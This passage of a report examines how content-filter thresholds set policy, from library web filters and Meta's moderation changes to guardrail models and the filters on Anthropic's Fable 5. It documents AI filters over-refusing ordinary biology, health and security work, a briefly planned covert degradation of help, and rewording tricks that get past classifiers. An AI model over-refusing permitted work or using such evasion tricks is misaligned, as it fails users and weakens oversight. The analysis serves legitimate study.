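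A filter's verdict also depends on how the user words a request. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reworded texts without changing their meaning and counted how often guardrail models reversed their verdicts. With Llama Guard 3, half of the texts that the model had confidently called unsafe became safe after rewording, while only 0.25% of the confidently safe ones became unsafe. Among texts with scores between 0.25 and 0.75, 83% changed. The exact figure, 83.33%, is what five out of six would give, so some of these groups were probably small. But all six models in the comparison reversed confident "unsafe" verdicts far more often than confident "safe" ones. Two people can therefore ask for the same forbidden thing and be treated differently, and the one who is refused can often get through by rephrasing.

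More detailed instructions help somewhat. When Palla and colleagues added facts and examples to the policy, average accuracy rose, though the gain varied by category. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that no prompt will be enough by itself, because the meaning of a post depends on context, time and intention. On this view, applying a rule requires deliberation and appeals as well as a good description of the rule.

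### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even when the categories, labels and training method are fixed, chance affects the resulting filter. Training usually starts from partly random settings and goes through the examples in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both. Engineers have no policy reason to prefer one seed to another.

To measure how much the seed matters, Gomez and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the seed. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a publicly available model and ran them on four collections of text. At least two versions disagreed on 34.2% of the texts. With a second type of classifier, of which they kept 16 versions, the figure was 23.9%.

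The paper's comparison to judges who flip a coin in a third of their cases overstates the problem. The 34.2% includes every text on which even one of the 35 versions dissented, so training more versions tends to raise it. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of texts. If the verdicts in the disputed third had been coin flips, they would have disagreed on about 17%. On a typical disputed text, about 30 versions gave one verdict and five gave the other.

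Still, if a service checked 10 million posts and the 8.3% rate applied, swapping one version for another would change the verdict on 830,000 of them. The rate on ordinary posts is probably lower, because researchers designed several of these collections to be hard for classifiers. On three of the four, the publicly available model was right only 58% to 68% of the time.

Human moderators also disagree with one another, so their verdict on a text can depend on who reviews it. Gomez and colleagues used texts that several people had labelled to check whether classifiers disagree only where people do. The classifiers disagreed more often where the annotators had disagreed, but they also disagreed about texts on which every annotator had given the same answer. The rate of conflicting verdicts also varied with the group attacked. With the first type of classifier, it was about 35% for texts attacking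 LGBTQ people, compared with about 30% for texts attacking women or men.

Examining the deployed model will not reveal this kind of luck, because it shows up only in comparison with versions that the company never used. A person whose post the filter removes can argue that the verdict was wrong, but can't find out that an equally good model would have left the post alone. The company could reduce the effect by training several versions and taking a majority vote, which costs more. If it doesn't, and nobody entitled to make the rule reviews the effects, the seed can meet all three conditions for making policy.

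### Settings that come with the product

A deployer can also adopt a policy by using a product in the most obvious way. Llama Guard's answer begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe". According to Microsoft's page on the model, a deployer can use the probability of that first word as a score and set a threshold for it. A deployer who only reads the word gets whichever one the model assigns the higher probability, which amounts to a threshold of about 50%. Few people who copy the sample code are likely to realise that they are treating a miss and a wrongful block as equally bad.

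The choice is more visible with Qwen3Guard, since someone has to decide how to treat items it labels "controversial". In Chu and colleagues' test, treating them as unsafe roughly tripled the rate of wrongful flags. Vendors of hosted filters, such as Google and Microsoft, make such choices through their default settings for any customer who doesn't change them.

The choice of vendor may matter even more than the settings. Kang and colleagues included hosted services from Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI in their comparison. The table shows the share of rule violations each service caught in four areas.

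| Area | Microsoft (Azure Content Safety) | Amazon (Bedrock Guardrail) | OpenAI (OmniMod API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online communities | 10.7% | 49.9% | 13.8% |
| GDPR | 0.3% | 35.6% | 10.5% |
| Finance | 0% | 53.0% | 9.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.8% | 79.7% | 46.9% |

These results depend on how Kang and colleagues configured each service, and a high catch rate may come with more wrongful flags. Microsoft's 0% for finance doesn't necessarily mean its filter is broken, because insider trading falls under none of the company's four default categories. But a bank that bought the service as a general safety filter without reading the list of categories would have almost no protection against the misconduct its own rules mainly cover. Kang and colleagues found that the 19 guardrails generally erred toward misses rather than wrongful flags, whereas Anthropic preferred the opposite for Fable 5.

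How much a deployer can change depends on the product. Meta and the Qwen team let anyone download their guardrail models, so a deployer can edit the category descriptions or set a new threshold without asking the developer. Customers of a hosted service can use only the controls the vendor provides. Kang and colleagues point out that Microsoft's and Amazon's services don't give customers an explicit score or confidence value. A customer who had worked out how bad each kind of error was, and chosen a threshold accordingly, would have no score to apply it to.

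Even when a product lets deployers rewrite the policy, the new policy may not fully replace the default. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, trained its SingGuard model to follow whatever rules the deployer supplies. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that the model gave the right verdict about 74% of the time in tests where the rules changed, compared with 65% for a general-purpose model.

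## What did web filters and social media moderation show?

Schools, libraries and social media companies were letting filter settings determine policy long before guardrail models existed. In several cases, a filter's strictness changed while the written rule stayed the same, and someone measured the result.

### Library filters and the librarian's switch

The Children's Internet Protection Act of December 2000 made filters a condition of certain US federal funding for schools and libraries. The filters had to block obscenity, child pornography and anything "harmful to minors", a standard that local communities would define (PBS, 2002). Congress did not specify how strict the filters should be. Each school or library could choose its own level, according to KHN's *Internet Filters Often Block Sex Education Sites, Study Says*.

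Caroline Richardson, a physician at the University of Michigan, and colleagues measured how much that choice mattered in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, a 2002 paper in the medical journal JAMA. They imitated teenagers' searches, 24 on health topics and 6 for pornography, and sorted the results into 2,467 health sites, 516 pornographic sites and about 1,000 others. Then they ran the sites through seven filtering products, six of them common in schools and libraries, each at two or three levels of strictness.

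| Setting | Health sites blocked (average) | Pornographic sites blocked (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Moderate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

In this sample, moving from the least restrictive setting to the moderate one blocked about 15 more pornographic sites and about 90 more health sites, or 6 health sites for each pornographic one. Moving from moderate to most restrictive blocked only about 5 more pornographic sites and nearly 470 more health sites, or roughly 90 for each. Because the percentages are rounded, the second ratio could be well above or below 90 to 1, but it's hard to imagine a school board voting for anything like it. Richardson and colleagues concluded that the setting affected the blocking of health information more than the choice of product did. Errors were also more common for some topics than the averages suggest. Even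 at the least restrictive setting, the filters blocked about 10% of the health sites found by searching for words such as "condoms" or "gay".

Few institutions seem to have used the setting that did the least damage. InternetNews' *Study* reported that only one school in a survey of 20 school districts and library systems used it, and that many schools and libraries used the strictest level. Richardson told the Associated Press (2002) that the people least likely to have the internet at home were also at the highest risk of some of the medical problems they might look up. Wrongful blocks in libraries therefore mostly affected people who had nowhere else to search.

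The products have changed since then, but parents still encounter both kinds of error. In *Parents' Survey*, a paper for the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, Tutor (2025) complains that filters often miss obscene material and can block too much information about medical treatment, drugs and relationships.

The outcome of the legal challenge to the Act depended on whether a person could override the filter. A federal court struck down the library requirement in spring 2002, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling six to three in *United States v. American Library Association* in June 2003. Nobody disputed that filters blocked much lawful material. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices, compared filtering to a library's usual freedom to choose its books. He answered the concern about wrongful blocks by noting that patrons could ask a librarian to unblock a site,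 and adults could ask to have the filter switched off. The government's lawyer had assured the Court that adults would not have to explain their requests.

The other two justices in the majority relied even more heavily on the option to turn the filter off. Justice Kennedy wrote that if librarians would unblock material for adults without significant delay, "there is little to this case". He added that if a library could not or would not do so, an adult could sue over that library's practice. Justice Breyer thought asking a librarian to unblock material was no worse than asking for a book from the closed stacks.

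But the Act only permits librarians to disable the filter and doesn't require them to, as Justice Souter objected in dissent. Justice Stevens, also dissenting, pointed out that patrons are unlikely to know what the filter is hiding, and so can't tell whether it is worth asking for it to be turned off. A library catalogue, by contrast, lists books kept in closed stacks. Stevens's objection applies most strongly to the sites in Richardson's study, since a teenager who gets nine results has no reason to suspect that the filter blocked a tenth, and may not want to ask a librarian about condoms. Under the largest funding programme, librarians may turn the filter off only for adults.

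Later events bore out Souter's worry. The North Central Regional Library in Washington State refused to turn off its filter for adults, though its staff would consider unblocking individual sites. The state's supreme court upheld the policy in 2010, and a federal judge did the same in 2012. Rhode Island's libraries had to comply with the law by July 2004. The ACLU of Rhode Island, a civil liberties group that opposed the law, complained that librarians had responded docilely and denied patrons material they were entitled to see. The Court had approved the filters on the understanding that librarians could override them, but neither the Court nor Congress made sure that the override worked.

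### Letting the copyright owner choose

YouTube took a different approach to copyright in 2007, when it introduced Content ID. A company that owns a large catalogue of music or film gives YouTube reference copies, and YouTube's software compares every upload with them. When part of an upload matches, the software does what the owner has chosen in advance. The owner can block the video, run advertisements on it and collect the money, or just track who watches it. Owners can vary this choice by country and by the length of the match, so they can ignore a five-second clip, claim the revenue from a longer one, and block a whole film.

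The owner therefore sets both the threshold and the consequence. Copyright law allows some copying without permission, for example for criticism or parody, but the software can only detect that two recordings match and can't determine whether the copying is lawful. If an owner tells it to claim every match, those exceptions have no practical effect on YouTube until someone objects.

An uploader who objects must first dispute the claim with the company that made it. The company has 30 days to respond and may confirm its own claim. If the uploader then appeals, the company must either drop the claim or send a formal legal demand to remove the video. Uploaders who appeal risk a penalty on their account if they lose.

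YouTube's first copyright transparency report counted about 722 million Content ID claims in the first half of 2021, more than 99% of them automatic. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million, or 0.5%, and won 60% of those disputes. By 2024, claims had reached about 2.2 billion a year, and uploaders still disputed fewer than 1%. Copyright owners usually chose to take the advertising money from claimed videos rather than block them.

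A dispute rate of 0.5% could mean that nearly every claim is correct, or that most uploaders don't think a few dollars of advertising revenue are worth disputing a claim with a record company. The 60% figure doesn't show which is true, because people are more likely to dispute claims that are clearly wrong, and because an uploader also wins when the owner lets the 30 days run out. But the figures do show that copyright owners lost or abandoned more than two million claims in six months.

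European law pushed other large platforms towards similar filters. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes them liable for infringing uploads unless, among other things, they have made best efforts to block works that copyright owners have identified. Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to annul the parts that in practice required filters, arguing that they violated freedom of expression. In *Poland v Parliament and Council*, decided in April 2022, the Court agreed that large platforms could comply only by checking uploads automatically in advance, and that this restricted expression. It still upheld the directive because of its safeguards.

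The Court read those safeguards strictly. The directive requires platforms to make their best efforts to block infringing uploads, but it requires them to ensure that lawful ones stay available. A filter that might block lawful uploads because it can't adequately distinguish them from unlawful ones is incompatible with freedom of expression. Platforms also don't have to block material if they would need to make their own legal assessment to tell whether it is lawful. The copyright owner has to supply enough information to make the infringement clear. Users must have a complaints procedure with human review for cases the filter gets wrong, but the Court treated this as an addition to an accurate filter, not a substitute for one.

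Taken literally, the Court's standard would rule out every filter, because all of them sometimes block lawful uploads. Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe, who had advised the Court on the case, accepted that some false positives were unavoidable but thought platforms should not use a tool that produced a significant number of them. Neither he nor the Court said what number would be significant. The Court decided which error is worse in a doubtful case, and left platforms and national legislatures to work out how to set filters accordingly.

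Germany's parliament had already done so in 2021. Under its law, a platform must presume that an upload is lawful if it uses less than half of someone else's work, combines it with other material and stays within certain limits: 15 seconds of film or sound, 160 characters of text, or 125 kilobytes of an image. The presumption does not cover uses that earn significant money. These limits are as arbitrary as any threshold an engineer might pick, since a 16-second parody is still a parody. But elected legislators debated and published them, and voters can remove those legislators.

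### YouTube without its reviewers

In March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic sent staff home, YouTube announced that it would rely more on software to remove videos without human review. Its rules for what people could post did not change. The company later explained that, with fewer reviewers, it had to choose between removing too little and too much, and it chose too much. For sensitive subjects such as violent extremism and child safety, it knowingly accepted less accurate removals.

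| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | about 41,000 | about 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | about 25% | about 50% |

Removals almost doubled and reinstatements roughly quadrupled. The comparison probably understates the change, because the first quarter included the last two weeks of March, when the new approach had already begun. But YouTube had also put extra staff on appeals, and more careful review could explain some of the increase in reinstatements.

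Uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of the 11.4 million removals, and the reinstated videos were 1.4% of all removals, compared with 0.7% in the previous quarter. These figures don't show that half of all removals were mistakes, since someone who has posted an extremist video is less likely to appeal than a history teacher. The true share of mistakes could be far higher than 1.4%, because many uploaders never check or don't bother to appeal, but the appeals can't show how much higher.

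YouTube reduced the effect on users by generally not issuing strikes, which can eventually close a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. A wrongful removal does less harm without a strike, so a stricter filter is easier to justify. By September YouTube was bringing human reviewers back, and from July to September it removed about 7.9 million videos.

YouTube's managers chose this setting, told the public about it in advance and published figures that let outsiders judge the result. This is the most open of the large-platform changes described here, but YouTube never published the thresholds, so users learned only the direction of the change.

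### Meta's thresholds in October 2023

Meta faced a similar shortage of reviewers after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel went to war in Gaza. In the first three days, it removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 items, over seven times the earlier daily rate according to UPI (2023). It also lowered the confidence its software needed before acting. Accounts of this often treat at least three separate changes as one.

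| What Meta's software did above the threshold | Where the lower threshold applied | Level | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hid hostile comments on Instagram | Parts of the Middle East, then lower still for the Palestinian territories | 80%, then 40%, then 25% | The Wall Street Journal, 21 October 2023 |
| Removed posts under four policies | Israel and Gaza, all languages | Undisclosed | Oversight Board, December 2023 |
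| Stopped recommending posts | Facebook, Instagram and Threads | Undisclosed | Meta's own announcement, 13 October 2023 |

The percentages come from *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments in the Palestinian Territories*, a Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner, Jeff Horwitz and Newley Purnell. Later accounts agree on the numbers but differ on where the thresholds applied and whether Meta hid or removed comments. Shtaya (2023), in *How Meta’s platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism*, lists Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories as the places where the 40% threshold applied, and writes that Meta removed comments, although hiding fits the original report better. Access Now's *It’s not a glitch* refers to the Middle East in general and to hiding comments. A letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the Office of Elizabeth Warren (2024), a US senator,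 also refers to hiding comments, but mentions only the drop from 80% to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories.

The second change affected whole posts. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had lowered the thresholds for removing posts under its policies on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement to violence, and bullying, and that this applied to everything posted from Israel and Gaza, in any language. Meta called the measures temporary but had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December 2023. The Board published no percentages, so the 25% figure can't explain why Meta removed any particular post.

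Of the three changes, Meta itself announced only the third, which was the mildest. Axios' *Social media firms scramble to curb wartime misinformation* (2023) reported that the company had lowered the threshold at which its software stopped recommending posts that might break the rules.

Meta set different comment thresholds after comments in the region rose five- to tenfold, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. A threshold of 40% worked well in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violent comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories. A spokesperson said that more comments from the territories broke the rules, so Meta lowered the threshold there until the results matched those elsewhere. Some employees objected in an internal forum.

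The spokesperson's argument depends on what equal treatment means. If a larger share of comments from one place is hostile, a uniform threshold will leave more hostile comments visible there. Meta could equalise what readers saw only by treating writers unequally. A comment that the software considered 30% likely to be hostile would disappear if a Palestinian in Ramallah wrote it, and stay up if an Israeli in Haifa did. Both aims are defensible. (In terms of the cost ratio that a threshold implies, Meta treated a missed hostile comment as one and a half times as bad as a wrongly hidden one in Haifa, and as three times as bad in Ramallah.)

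The argument also assumes that a score of 30% means the same thing in every language and dialect, and Meta had been warned that it might not. In September 2022 BSR, a consultancy that Meta had commissioned, published a review of how the company had moderated posts during an earlier outbreak of fighting, in May 2021. BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user. It suspected that the Arabic classifiers made more errors on the Palestinian dialect, and that some posts had gone to reviewers who didn't understand it. If so, a lower threshold for Palestinians would have flagged extra harmless comments from the people whose comments the software classified least accurately.

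BSR found the opposite error in Hebrew, where more posts that broke the rules had stayed up. It thought this was largely because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic in 2021 but none in Hebrew. BSR cautioned that nobody knew how much content from Israel or the Palestinian territories violated the rules, so there was no correct removal rate to compare against, and that Meta's internal data was not reliable enough to publish in detail. It also saw cases where each error went the other way, including praise of Hamas that stayed up and Israeli accounts that Meta penalised by mistake.

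According to Lawfare, Meta promised to carry out 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations fully and 4 partly, was still assessing 6, and declined 1. Shtaya recounts that by September 2023 Meta had told the Oversight Board it had a working Hebrew classifier. The next month, according to the Journal's report as quoted by The Intercept (2023), the company acknowledged internally that it had not been using the classifier on Instagram comments because it lacked the data to make it work properly. Whatever threshold Meta set for hostile comments had no effect on those in Hebrew if no classifier was scoring them.

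BSR's review also contains a clearer example of a rule that nobody with the authority to make it had chosen. In May 2021, an employee of one of Meta's contractors was updating a list of blocked hashtags from US Treasury data, which included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. The employee added #AlAqsa, which people were using to discuss events at the Al-Aqsa mosque, one of Islam's holiest. Instagram hid the hashtag from search results until users complained. No classifier or threshold was involved, and the employee could edit the list without anyone checking the change.

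### Two videos before the Oversight Board

The Oversight Board reviewed two removals from the first weeks of the war and decided both within 12 days of announcing the cases. The removals involved different mechanisms, though they can look like examples of the same problem.

The first, in the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, concerned the video from Gaza that a classifier removed. Meta then rejected the user's appeal based on the same kind of score. Meta's policy banned videos showing visible internal organs, but when Meta looked again after the Board took the case, it couldn't tell whether any were visible. It added that the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen either way, because the user posted it to raise awareness. The Board noted that Meta's automated systems did not seem able to apply a warning screen on those grounds, even though the written policy allowed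 it.

The case is good evidence about automated appeals but weaker evidence about thresholds. The lower threshold may have made the error more likely, as the Board suggested, but Meta had rejected the appeal because its classifiers showed "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. If the first score was equally high, the software would have removed the video under the old threshold too, and the error came from what the classifier had learned and the lack of any human check.

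The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* decision concerned a video of a woman begging Hamas gunmen not to kill her. Meta had put a copy of the video into a matching bank, a store of known items, and its systems automatically removed other copies without estimating whether they broke a rule. The written policy at the time banned footage of the moment of a terrorist attack on visible victims, even when shared to condemn the attack, so the removal was correct under that policy.

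Families of the hostages were sharing such footage to draw attention to them, and from about 20 October Meta began allowing it behind a warning screen. The exception covered only accounts in Meta's "cross-check" programme, which gives selected users additional human review. Meta extended it to everyone on 16 November, for new posts only, and announced it publicly on 5 December. Meta said it had not had enough reviewers to include everyone sooner. For almost four weeks, only people on the cross-check list could post the video, and users did not know the exception existed. The Board objected that Meta had always described cross-check as a way to prevent mistakes, not as a way to give some users more permissive rules.

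In both cases the Board received an explanation of Meta's software, judged Meta's actions and issued a binding decision, though Meta had already restored both videos. The decisions had little effect on the software's settings. In *Hostages Kidnapped from Israel* (2023), Meta welcomed the ruling and said there would be no further updates because the Board had made no recommendations, so Meta could leave its thresholds unchanged.

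### What nobody could measure

No one outside Meta knows how many harmless posts the lower thresholds removed. Human Rights Watch collected 1,050 cases of suppressed posts in October and November 2023, and 1,049 of them were peaceful expressions of support for Palestinians. It had asked for examples of any viewpoint, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, but warned that the people who responded were not a representative sample. Most of the posts were in English, and they came from more than 60 countries. Meta had lowered its thresholds only for Israel and Gaza, so many of the cases must have had other causes. Human Rights Watch put much of the blame on Meta's broad ban on praising "dangerous organisations" and on government requests.

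In over 300 of these cases, users showed that they had been unable to appeal a restriction on their account. An appeal rate like YouTube's leaves out wrongful restrictions that users cannot appeal. Human Rights Watch also noted that Meta publishes no error rates for its automated moderation.

Senator Warren asked Meta for the figures. Meta replied in January 2024 that it had removed or marked as disturbing more than 2.2 million items in Hebrew and Arabic in the nine days after the attack, but it did not separate the two languages. It admitted lowering its confidence level but did not mention a lower threshold for Palestinians. In March, Warren's office asked for every regional threshold change of the past five years, with the place, dates, language, reason, level and number of posts affected. The request was modest, and Meta would have needed most of this information to judge whether its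 own measure was working.

### Meta turns the other way

In January 2025 Meta moved its thresholds in the opposite direction. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that the company would require much higher confidence before its software removed a post. Meta would focus automated scanning on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, and would usually wait for a user report before acting on lesser ones. Meta was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and Kaplan estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. Zuckerberg acknowledged in a video that the change meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

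In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. On Facebook, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, and bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed the rise in violent and graphic content partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes and partly to people sharing more of it. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct.

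These numbers suggest that the earlier thresholds had made Meta too quick to remove many kinds of post, since it halved its mistakes while harmful views rose by a few in every 10,000. But Meta also rewrote its hate speech policy on the same day, permitting some insults it had previously banned, so the new thresholds can't account for all of the fall in mistakes and removals. The share of harmful views also doesn't show how the harm was distributed. If the additional abuse went mainly to a small minority of users, their experience could have become much worse while the average barely changed.

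Meta's ownership of the platform is the legal basis for both the October 2023 change and the January 2025 change. The 2025 change was far more public, but the Oversight Board still complained that Meta had announced it hastily, outside its regular procedure, and had not said whether it first assessed the effects on human rights. As in 2023, Meta gave no threshold for any policy.

### From public posts to private conversations

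Much of this also applies to AI companies. Like Meta, they can tighten a filter in an afternoon without changing the written rule. Like the libraries in Richardson's study, they can end up blocking many harmless requests to stop the last few harmful ones. Richardson's method also carries over almost unchanged. The hospital researchers who put 500 health questions to Fable 5 did what Richardson's team had done with health sites two decades earlier.

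But a private conversation, unlike a post, normally has no audience. When Instagram hid #AlAqsa, thousands of people noticed at the same time and could compare what they saw, and Meta published an explanation within days. Someone whose chatbot declines a question about a tumour sees only that refusal and can't easily learn whether others got the same one. The library patron in Stevens's dissent is a closer comparison than the Instagram user, because the patron and the chatbot user are both trying to read something without knowing what the filter has withheld. An AI filter may even stop an answer from being written, which leaves a reviewer no blocked page or video to examine.

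False negatives are also harder to see with chatbots. On a public platform, a record company can find a pirated song and the target of an insult can report it. When a chatbot gives somebody dangerous instructions, usually the only person who sees them is the one who wanted them. Meta can estimate how often users see violent posts by sampling what it shows to the public. To get a similar figure, an AI company has to look through private conversations, which many users would mind more than an occasional wrongful block.

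Chatbots can also cause a different kind of harm from social media posts, which can justify stricter filter settings. A hateful post does damage roughly in proportion to how many people see it, so a platform can wait for a report before removing it. If a model explains how to make a pathogen more contagious, a single reader could cause a catastrophe, and nobody can take the answer back. This argument applies only to requests whose worst outcome is catastrophic. For most other requests, a wrongly blocked chatbot user has one advantage over the owner of the Al-Shifa video, because they can rephrase the question and try again immediately.

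## What happened when AI companies put filters in front of their models?

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said that the model's filters were too strict. In April it had judged an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability, and had given it only to selected organisations that defend important software. To sell a comparable model to everyone, Anthropic needed filters that would keep that ability from most customers. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that it wanted to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", and hoped to narrow them later. It has since changed the settings several times and explained most of the changes in public.

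### How Fable 5's filters work

The filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model.

The hacking filter has two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on Fable's abilities and risks. A small classifier screens all traffic by reading Fable's internal activity, and it passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the filter on examples of forbidden exchanges, imitations of the jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a filter) that worried it most, and attacks generated by its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out alone, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

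Anthropic also wanted the filters to catch dual-use requests, which could serve either a good or a bad purpose. In its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic gave the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A drug company and a poisoner would ask for help with such work in much the same way, and a skilled poisoner will try to sound legitimate.

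Anthropic deliberately blocks some questions that are probably harmless but close to dual-use requests. This safety margin means that someone disguising a dangerous request has to make it look much more innocent to get it through. At launch, the margin was so wide that the filter blocked most biology questions.

Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it widened that set because well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research and because models had become much better at real scientific work. In one of its tests, six biologists with PhDs each worked with an AI specialist to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without an expert in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. The graders estimated that the teams had done in 16 hours what would otherwise take 40 to 95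 working days. Six teams are too few to prove that the model makes expertise unnecessary, but the result gave Anthropic serious reason to worry about who else might use the model.

When a filter flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Opus model answers instead, with a notice. Software developers who connect their products to Fable get no fallback unless they set one up. Without one, their users' flagged requests fail, and the developer's software receives a reason.

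According to Anthropic's help page, the filters check everything Fable reads, including files and search results, so a web page can trigger a switch to Opus even if the user typed nothing suspicious. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user changes it back. Even then the filter may fire again, because the original request is still part of the conversation. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before Fable has written anything, including those its biology filter stops, to make coordinated attacks on the filters more expensive. A biologist whose harmless question the filter blocks may therefore pay for the question and again for Opus's answer.

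### What the filters blocked

Some early examples were absurd. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that asking Fable "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered a downgrade, though the same question soon worked normally. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that Fable would not discuss its own system card. The Decoder quoted a user who wrote, "As a scientist, this is perhaps the most useless model I've ever tried."

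People who defend computer systems had similar trouble. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told CSO that Fable had rerouted everyday work such as basic forensics and responding to break-ins. Even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the filters "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

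Anthropic reported that the filters fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes routine uses of Fable, such as writing emails. Independent testers found much higher rates on some kinds of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collected their results. The table combines them with results from Anthropic's own tests and the hospital researchers' 500 health questions.

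| What people asked Fable 5 to do | Share diverted or refused |
|---|---|
| All early sessions (Anthropic) | under 5% |
| Economically useful tasks (Artificial Analysis) | about 8% |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 9% |
| Programming tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 20.9% |
| Long tasks for AI agents (Agents' Last Exam) | about 35% |
| Consumer health questions (Adiniaev and colleagues) | 48.6% |
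| Attacks on browser software (ExploitBench) | 99.3% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions (Vals AI) | nearly 100% |

These rates are not directly comparable because some count sessions and others count tasks or questions, and because benchmarks contain more advanced science and security work than ordinary traffic. But the rates show that a filter could block almost everything a biologist asks and still fit the 5% average.

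How much a flag affects the user also varies, depending on whether another model answers the blocked question. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, scored Fable twice, once with Opus answering the blocked questions and once with every block counted as a failure. Fable's overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The difference consists of questions that Fable's filters blocked and Opus then answered correctly, so the filters must have blocked more than a third of the test. Opus could answer most of the blocked questions, so users would have lost little if their product had this fallback. Without it, they would have got no answer to those questions.

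Opus was a poorer substitute for harder work. In Anthropic's tests on Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 (the same model as Fable but with some filters lifted) scored 88.0%, Fable 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. The filters removed about 70% of the new model's advantage over the old one, although they intervened in only a fifth of the attempts. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of more ordinary software repairs, Fable scored 80% and Mythos 80.3%, so the filters made almost no difference.

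These tests measured how often the filters fired and how many answers became worse, but none measured the effect on research or security work, such as a delayed experiment or a flaw that nobody fixed in time.

### The safeguard users couldn't see

Anthropic originally did not tell users when the filter on AI development affected their answers. It announced on page 13 of the system card that Fable would give less effective help with requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the infrastructure to train a large language model or designing specialised chips. Unlike the other filters, this one would not hand the request to Opus or display a notice, so Fable would appear to answer normally.

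Anthropic listed three possible methods: altering the user's prompt before it reached the model, adjusting the model's internal activity while it generated a response, or applying a small amount of extra training to change its behaviour. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison (2026) quoted the passage at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic removed the estimate when it revised the card on 11 June.

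Early prototypes of the safeguard made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly at reasoning and show apparent distress. Anthropic said it had fixed these problems before launch. The company had also consulted the model about the plan, and it gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard, interviewed them and recorded their concerns.

The public reaction began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported criticism from both the company's regular opponents and AI safety experts who usually sided with it. Behnam Neyshabur, who previously co-led Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, said the policy would hinder people who use AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging everyone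 else's.

These critics disagreed about what was wrong. Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was within its rights to use visible filters, however annoying, and asked why it hadn't used one for requests about AI development too. He couldn't accept a model becoming less intelligent without his being told. For Howard, a visible notice would not have solved the problem, since Anthropic would still have been restricting its competitors' research.

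Anthropic reversed the policy on the evening of 10 June, the day after the launch. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus, as flagged biology and hacking requests already did. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and explained its original reasoning. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces that explanation, which was that users can probe a visible filter, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower, so Anthropic could ship it quickly with very few false positives.

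An attacker who can see each switch knows that the last attempt failed and can keep rewording until one succeeds. One user reported, perhaps jokingly, that Fable would help with research on how models work as long as the prompt included "for safety reasons" every six words and never used the word "improve". The company then has to block a wider range of similar requests, including more harmless ones. Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would mean more false positives for a while.

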